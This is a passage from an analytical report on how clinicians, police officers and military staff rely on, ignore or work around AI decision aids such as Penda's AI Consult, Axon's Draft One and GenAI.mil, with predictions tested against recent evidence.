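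The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

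AI Consult may still help a few patients a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinical officer who says it led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A trial of this size can't show how often that happens.

The trial introduced no extra incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28 per cent. Implementation failure could therefore explain part of the weak result. Some clinicians without the tool may also have learned from it during the earlier study, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

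### Informing, measuring and redesigning

Each kind of method for changing practice deals with a different obstacle. Workshops and leaflets inform staff, audit and tracking measure what staff do, and task redesign makes the recommended action easier.

Informing works best when people lack a skill and are free to use it once they learn it. Officers who took the procedural justice course could apply it in their next conversation. The trauma therapists' clinics did not offer the 90-minute appointments needed for prolonged exposure, and training alone left the therapists' use of it almost unchanged.

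Measurement helps when staff think they are doing better than they are. Many Penda clinicians were surprised by their ranking, as some English intensive care staff had been by their infection rates. Measurement also makes occupational culture support the reform, because people care what respected colleagues think of them. Michigan's programme used its infection data similarly. In the penalty model described earlier, a published ranking raises the penalty for ignoring good advice, but it could equally raise the penalty for rejecting bad advice.

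Redesigning work can achieve more than either of the other methods when it removes tasks or gives people time. Swedish radiologists did not have to remember to let AI sort their scans, and therapists attended consultation when their clinics set aside the hours. A prompt is a weaker kind of redesign because it gives busy people advice but also adds to their work. At Penda, automatic alerts replaced a button that clinicians often failed to click, but the alerts had little effect on the left-in-red rate in the first month. It therefore makes sense to combine methods, as veterans' hospitals did when they trained whole surgical teams to use the checklist.

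These trials provide little evidence about how long the gains last. The Dallas experiment ran for 13 weeks and Penda's active deployment for seven. In the audit and feedback review, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, contrary to what the reviewers expected. Trials may repeat feedback where staff are hardest to change, so this association doesn't show that repetition is harmful. But it gives managers no reason to assume that another year of monthly reports will bring further improvement.

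### Does monitoring breed ritual compliance?

Staff who are measured may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the work. Many English intensive care units responded to Matching Michigan by collecting data and doing little else. Penda's figures don't rule out the same problem. Clinicians who used AI Consult wrote longer notes, and because the tool assessed only what was in the notes, a clinician could clear a red alert by examining the patient again or by typing that the examination had been normal.

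Korom and colleagues recognise part of this risk. They also had language models rate the visits, and the models' ratings mostly showed larger improvements than the doctors' did. Clinicians had been writing for one language model, and another then rated their work. The researchers suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason for the difference, since a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

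Independent doctors did find diagnostic errors more often in visits where the diagnosis was left in red. They found errors in 46 per cent of those visits, compared with 21 per cent of visits where it ended in green. But these doctors also saw only the notes, so they could not tell whether better notes meant better care.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. Doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. Doctors at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients without knowing which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. No one was ranking these health workers, so pressure from monitoring can't explain why the two groups of doctors reached different assessments. A written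 record can improve more than the care it describes, even when nobody is trying to game it.

The danger therefore depends largely on what managers measure. A vehicle tracker records where a car was, whatever the officer writes in the log, though a crew could still park at a hot spot and do nothing. Observers recorded how the trained officers spoke to people, and that behavior is harder to fake for months than a completed form. Penda could test its measure by having a second clinician re-examine a few randomly chosen patients each week and comparing the findings with the original notes. If clinicians with low left-in-red rates did no better on those checks, Penda would know that it was rewarding paperwork.

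## Predictions for AI decision aids, tested against recent use

The evidence on checklists, crime maps, drug alerts and other tools supports six predictions about how operators will treat AI decision aids. Each prediction applies under a condition that an organisation can check for in advance, and each should produce evidence in the organisation's records. The confidence levels are judgments, not calculations. "High" means a prediction should hold in at least four out of five organisations that meet its condition, and "moderate" means about two out of three.

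| Condition | Prediction | Sign in the records | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output saves effort and serves the result the unit is judged on | Operators rely on it more than guidance allows | Signed-off work contains errors that a required check would have caught | High |
| The output conflicts with craft knowledge or duties to peers | Operators ignore it or comply only as a ritual | Forms are complete, but the action they stand for is missing | Moderate |
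| Operators get more blame for one kind of error than for another | Overrides shift towards the mistake that costs the operator less | Override rates change when the rules on blame change, although the aid's accuracy does not | Moderate |
| Several units work under one policy | They use the aid very differently | Differences exceed chance and remain when units have similar cases | High |
| The organisation bans a useful tool and offers no workable substitute | Some staff use the tool anyway | Network logs show visits to banned tools | High |
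| Operators repeatedly see the aid proved right | They check it less | Reviews get shorter, and operators catch fewer planted errors of equal difficulty | Moderate |

The use of AI in 2025 and 2026 provides an early test of these predictions. Police officers have signed reports drafted by software, clinicians have consulted chatbots their employers had not approved, and the Pentagon has offered general AI assistants to its whole workforce.

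### Drafts that save effort

*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes Draft One, a program that hundreds of American police departments use. Made by the body-camera company Axon, it transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and drafts a report, which the officer must edit and approve. Officers have good reason to welcome it. In Fortune (2024), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called data entry "a tedious part of the job that they hate" and said no other Axon product had received such a positive reaction.

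The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires officers to sign a statement that they have reviewed the report, made any necessary edits and are willing to testify to its accuracy, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. But EFF also found that Axon's Draft One does not keep its drafts, so nobody can compare them with the finished reports. An Axon manager said this was deliberate, to spare customers "more disclosure headaches". Fradella and White note that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10 per cent of the narrative themselves, but that figure does not measure how carefully anyone read the text the software supplied.

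Departments could check whether officers read the drafts, but many have chosen not to. Axon offers a setting that plants a nonsensical sentence in each draft for the officer to find and delete. Techdirt's *ACLU Points Out More Problems With AI-Generated Police Reports* reports that Axon's chief executive has said most agencies leave the setting off. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) reports that some departments also turned off features that show which reports AI wrote. If officers at these departments sign drafts unread, their managers share the responsibility.

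Even officers who read the drafts can miss errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers tried to correct mistakes in prewritten reports. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. However, nobody had trained them to edit AI-generated text, and they may have taken less care than they would with a real case.

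The best evidence against over-reliance comes from Manchester, New Hampshire, whose police department was the first to test Draft One. *No Man's Hand* (2024) describes a randomised trial there in which the software did not speed up report writing. Techdirt, quoting a Forbes investigation, says officers spent a lot of time removing irrelevant details, correcting mistakes and adding facts the software had missed. Manchester stopped using Draft One in 2024.

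This result falls partly outside the prediction, since a draft that needs so much correcting doesn't save effort. But many of the Manchester officers thought the drafts saved time and still edited them heavily, so that belief is evidently not enough to make people careless with a tool.

People in other occupations have accepted AI drafts more readily. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examines 108 reports by analysts who investigate possible attacks on computer networks. In 59 of them, the analyst kept at least 95 per cent of the draft. In 28, the analyst kept less than 75 per cent. That means substantial rewriting, because even a report written from scratch scores about 50 per cent on this measure. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people who tested AI systems for faults submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. One participant said, "i didn't spend much time actually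 thinking about it."

These counts alone don't prove over-reliance, because an accurate draft needs no edits, but Draft One's reports probably do need them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes AI-drafted police reports, describes an experiment in which 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports without knowing which 20 came from Draft One. They rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. Yet they approved both kinds equally often, so a supervisor's signature may be a weak safeguard.

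Another drafting system did better. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), its developers had experts compare 113 pairs of reports written with and without its help. The assisted reports scored significantly higher on two of six measures, one of them terminology, and about the same on the rest. The amount of editing a draft needs, and the harm from not editing it, therefore depend on the product.

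TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* describes Pentagon officials also using the department's AI platform to draft reports that Congress requires. There were about 1,400 of these reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Whether this is over-reliance depends on how well staff check the drafts, and no public data show that.

High confidence is still reasonable because the pattern also appears in the face recognition arrests, where detectives needed to solve a case and the software supplied a suspect. The prediction is weakest where the output contains obvious mistakes that the operator will be held responsible for.

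### Advice that conflicts with craft knowledge

Many officers in Philadelphia dismissed crime forecasts that contradicted their knowledge of the district, and staying in the predicted squares meant leaving calls to their colleagues. Officers seem to have objected less to Draft One, perhaps because few of them regard paperwork as the skilled part of the job. Similarly, when the network security analysts used only part of a draft, their most common edit was to keep the analysis intact and delete the recommended action. They may have been protecting their right to decide what to do, as Abbott's theory would predict, or the recommendations may have been poor.

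The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, shows how hard it can be to tell real use from ritual compliance. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. According to Lawfare, a memo from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told staff to make AI part of their work "every single day". A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop, a defence news site, that GenAI.mil had been "shoved into our face" without training, and decided not to use it for now.

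He was unusual, if the official counts are a guide. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department had 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million users of GenAI.mil by June. Fortune (2026) put the number at 1.7 million by September, out of about 3 million staff, as the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok. But a user might be someone who has logged in once. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives a more useful pair of figures from May:

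57 million prompts ÷ 1.3 million users = about 44 prompts per user

A user who sent one prompt every working day would reach 44 prompts in about nine weeks, and the platform had been open for more than five months. A minority of enthusiasts probably sent a large share of the prompts, so the typical user sent fewer than 44. TechRadar's figure of 1.5 million daily users is therefore hard to believe.

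Low use could mean ritual compliance, since someone ordered to use AI can log in, ask one question and leave. It could also mean that the tool is useful but most people need it only occasionally. To tell these apart, the Pentagon could compare what staff asked in the weeks after an order with what they asked when nobody was checking whether they used the tool.

Confidence in this prediction is only moderate because conflicts with craft knowledge often come with other problems. The enlisted leader was already sceptical of AI, but he also had no training and no clear guidance on which military tasks he could use the platform for. In addition, Spanish police leave nearly every VioGén score unchanged, although judging danger is surely part of their craft.

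### Who gets the blame

Commanders may have good reason to follow AI recommendations to avoid blame. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that a commander who trusts intuition and is wrong may look reckless, whereas one who follows an AI recommendation can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. In the penalty model described earlier, that commander should follow the aid even when it is wrong in most of the cases where the two disagree.

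Officers who use Draft One face the opposite pressure, at least in principle. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have told police they will not accept reports written with AI. Their memo, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who swears to such a report may face questions about it from defence lawyers for years. These risks should make officers edit the drafts closely or write the reports themselves.

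But officers can be blamed only for errors that somebody finds. Fradella and White point out that nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, and that the police report is often the main account used to settle a case. If nobody compares the report with the video, a heavy penalty is unlikely to affect how officers work. EFF adds that, since no record shows who wrote which sentence, an officer who lied in a report could blame the software.

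The prediction is plausible but depends mostly on this kind of reasoning, since no published study seems to have linked operators' overrides to the blame they expected. It is also easy to explain any pattern by blame after the fact. A fair test would first establish which mistakes operators fear most. A police force could then start checking a random sample of reports against the video in some districts but not others. If officers in the districts with checks edited their drafts more while using the same software, expected blame would be the likely reason.

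### Differences between units

Seventeen English intensive care units responded to the same infection programme in very different ways, and only one of three radiology departments in an American hospital found a way to use its AI tool's results. AI drafting shows some similar variation. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* reports that police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge, Colorado, kept the planted-sentence check, while those in Arvada and Westminster switched it off. Because each department has its own rules, this example shows differences in policy rather than differences in practice under one policy. EFF's observation that time savings vary within a single department is more relevant to differences in practice.

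Small units will also differ by chance. Suppose every ward in a hospital overrides half its alerts on average, and each receives 20 alerts a month. In any month, about 19 wards in 20 will override between 30 and 70 per cent of their alerts, even though their staff behave identically. A manager who sees one ward at 30 per cent and another at 70 could easily attribute this chance difference to culture.

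GenAI.mil could provide a good test because soldiers, sailors and marines all use it. The U.S. Marine Corps order *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* moves general-purpose AI use onto the platform, partly to standardise the user's experience. Past experience suggests that people will still use the same software differently. The Pentagon could test this by publishing usage figures for units that do the same job.

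The armed forces may be able to narrow the differences more than hospitals or police forces can. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that militaries have unusual control over their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, and they had studied AI as part of their education. But Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers who tested them, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Large differences between units will probably remain until more soldiers receive similar training.

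### Bans and unapproved use

Much of the evidence on unapproved AI in health care comes from a December 2025 survey of 518 American clinicians and administrators. Seventeen per cent said they had used an AI tool their organisation had not authorised, and another 40 per cent had come across one without using it. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* reports that about one in ten had used such a tool for direct patient care. When asked why they used unapproved tools, about half said they wanted to work faster, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists.

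The survey's sponsor, Wolters Kluwer, sells AI to hospitals and benefits if they worry about unofficial AI. But staff also have reason to conceal their use of it, so 17 per cent could be too low. A smaller survey by Black Book Market Research found that 58 per cent of 136 front-line staff had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for work in the past month, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*. They used chatbots to draft letters to patients, write emails and summarise clinical information. The 58 per cent figure is higher partly because it counts any use of a general chatbot, including use that no rule forbade.

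It is less clear that the lack of an approved tool is to blame. Pennic (2026), in *The Shadow AI Crisis*, says clinicians often turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones are missing or inadequate. Digital Health Insights' *Shadow AI emerges as one of healthcare's biggest security risks* (2026) says many use them even where vetted ones are available. Both accounts could be true if the vetted tools are slow or can't do the task. But after staff have avoided an approved tool, anyone can defend the prediction by saying the tool was never workable. A hospital should decide beforehand what counts as workable, for example a tool that drafts a patient letter as well and as quickly as ChatGPT.

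The people who write the rules may also not know what the work requires. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 30 per cent of administrators but only 9 per cent of clinicians helped develop AI policy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. An administrator can therefore approve a tool that meets every security requirement but lacks the function nurses need most.

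Some police officers also use AI without their leaders' knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists says some officers already use free public AI tools, which can leak confidential details of a case. West Midlands Police got a reference to a football match that never happened from an AI tool that its leaders did not know staff were using. King County's prosecutors have banned AI-assisted narratives without giving officers another way to save time, so some officers there probably use AI and don't mention it, which would be hard to detect. Policing Insight reports that police chiefs whose departments used Draft One did not know which reports it had drafted, because officers were pasting the text into their own reports.

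California made concealment harder with a law, signed in October 2025, that requires police to label AI-assisted reports and record who used AI to create them. As EFF described the bill before it passed, it also required agencies to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. Researchers could use those drafts to measure how much officers edit. But the rule can only work for tools the department knows about, because an officer who describes an incident to a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no draft on the department's system.

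We are highly confident only that a ban of this kind will produce some unapproved use, and much less certain how far an approved substitute would reduce it. GenAI.mil gave most Pentagon staff an approved assistant within a few months. The Pentagon could use network logs to check whether visits to outside chatbots fell, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Checking an aid that is usually right

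The older studies that the West Point researchers cite suggest that people check a reliable machine less. Hardly anyone has tested this by following operators of current AI systems for months. The closest recent evidence comes from *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), in which beginners wrote spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers. They deleted much less from good AI drafts than from poor ones, and with good drafts they took less than half as long as when writing from scratch. They could still miss subtle inaccuracies.

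Less editing of a better draft is not a fault in itself. The danger is that people miss a larger share of the remaining errors, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a police force files 10,000 AI-drafted reports a year, and one in ten drafts contains a serious error. Officers know the software is unreliable, read carefully and catch 60 per cent of the errors:

10,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 400 errors in the final reports

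An update then cuts the error rate to one in fifty. Officers rarely see a mistake any more, so they skim the drafts and catch only 20 per cent:

10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.20) = 160 errors in the final reports

The software's error rate has fallen by 80 per cent, but the number of errors that reach prosecutors has fallen by only 60 per cent. The update is still a large improvement. But if the error rate had only halved, to one in twenty, and officers had relaxed their checking just as much, the final reports would contain 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 400 errors, as many as before.

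Officers could also catch a smaller share of errors while reading just as carefully, because the easiest errors may disappear first. In Utah, a drafting tool picked up the sound of *The Princess and the Frog* from a television and reported that an officer had turned into a frog, an error any reader would catch. A later error, which Fradella and White take from Australian news reports, was much more dangerous. An officer was testing Draft One on a past domestic violence case, and the draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the video, she said there had been no threats. The officer caught the mistake, but a tired officer could easily have missed it because it fitted the rest of the story.

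To measure how carefully officers check drafts, a department would therefore have to plant believable errors every month, keep them equally hard to spot, and count how many go uncorrected. Axon's nonsensical sentences show only whether an officer has read the draft at all. The department would also have to remove any remaining planted errors before the report reached a prosecutor.

Sometimes operators should intervene less. According to Kahn, the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer does better without their input. The pilots still monitor the launch closely. People who write guidance for AI decision aids could likewise drop checks that no longer catch anything, as long as someone keeps measuring whether those checks would catch anything now.

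### Where older evidence may not apply

Most of the research behind these predictions concerns tools that produce a score, an alert or a map. A doctor who sees a drug alert has already chosen a drug and can compare that choice with the warning. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an officer who starts from a complete draft may never record an independent memory of the incident. After reading that the suspect was holding a knife, the officer may come to remember one. Over-reliance on drafts could therefore be worse than the older studies suggest. Counting overrides will not reveal it, because an officer can rewrite half the sentences and still leave a false one unchanged.

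Operators also influence a general assistant's answers. The Philadelphia officers could not ask the forecasting software a leading question, but a detective can ask a chatbot for evidence that a suspect is dangerous, and rephrase the question if the answer is disappointing. This could make it easier to find support for what they already believe. Repurposing is also harder to define for a general assistant, since a program that drafts emails, summarises intelligence and answers medical questions has no single intended purpose.

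Clinicians have brought in chatbots that their managers are trying to keep out, whereas theories of adoption mostly begin with managers who choose a tool and workers who resist it. Gabbay and le May found that family doctors learn largely from trusted colleagues, and a doctor can recommend a chatbot to a colleague as easily as a drug. Occupational culture may therefore spread an AI tool faster than any official programme could, but without the explanation of its limits that official training would give.

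AI systems also change faster than researchers can study them. When Westword described Draft One, the program ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Manchester had already stopped using Draft One. Findings about a program's accuracy may be out of date before they are published. Findings about time, incentives and supervision should last longer, because a software update does not give a nurse more time or change what a sergeant rewards. But what operators have learned about an aid could stop applying after an update. The lung radiologists who worked out how to question their tool might have to start again if a new version made different mistakes.

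Switching between models could cause similar trouble, because leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Error rates in police reports also varied between AI products in the Carnegie Mellon project, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After some months with a model that rarely guesses, someone may reasonably get used to treating confident answers as correct. If their employer then replaces it with a model that guesses often, that habit immediately becomes dangerous, even if the new model answers more questions correctly. Employers would need to tell staff about the change and show them examples of the new model's wrong answers before they used it for real work.
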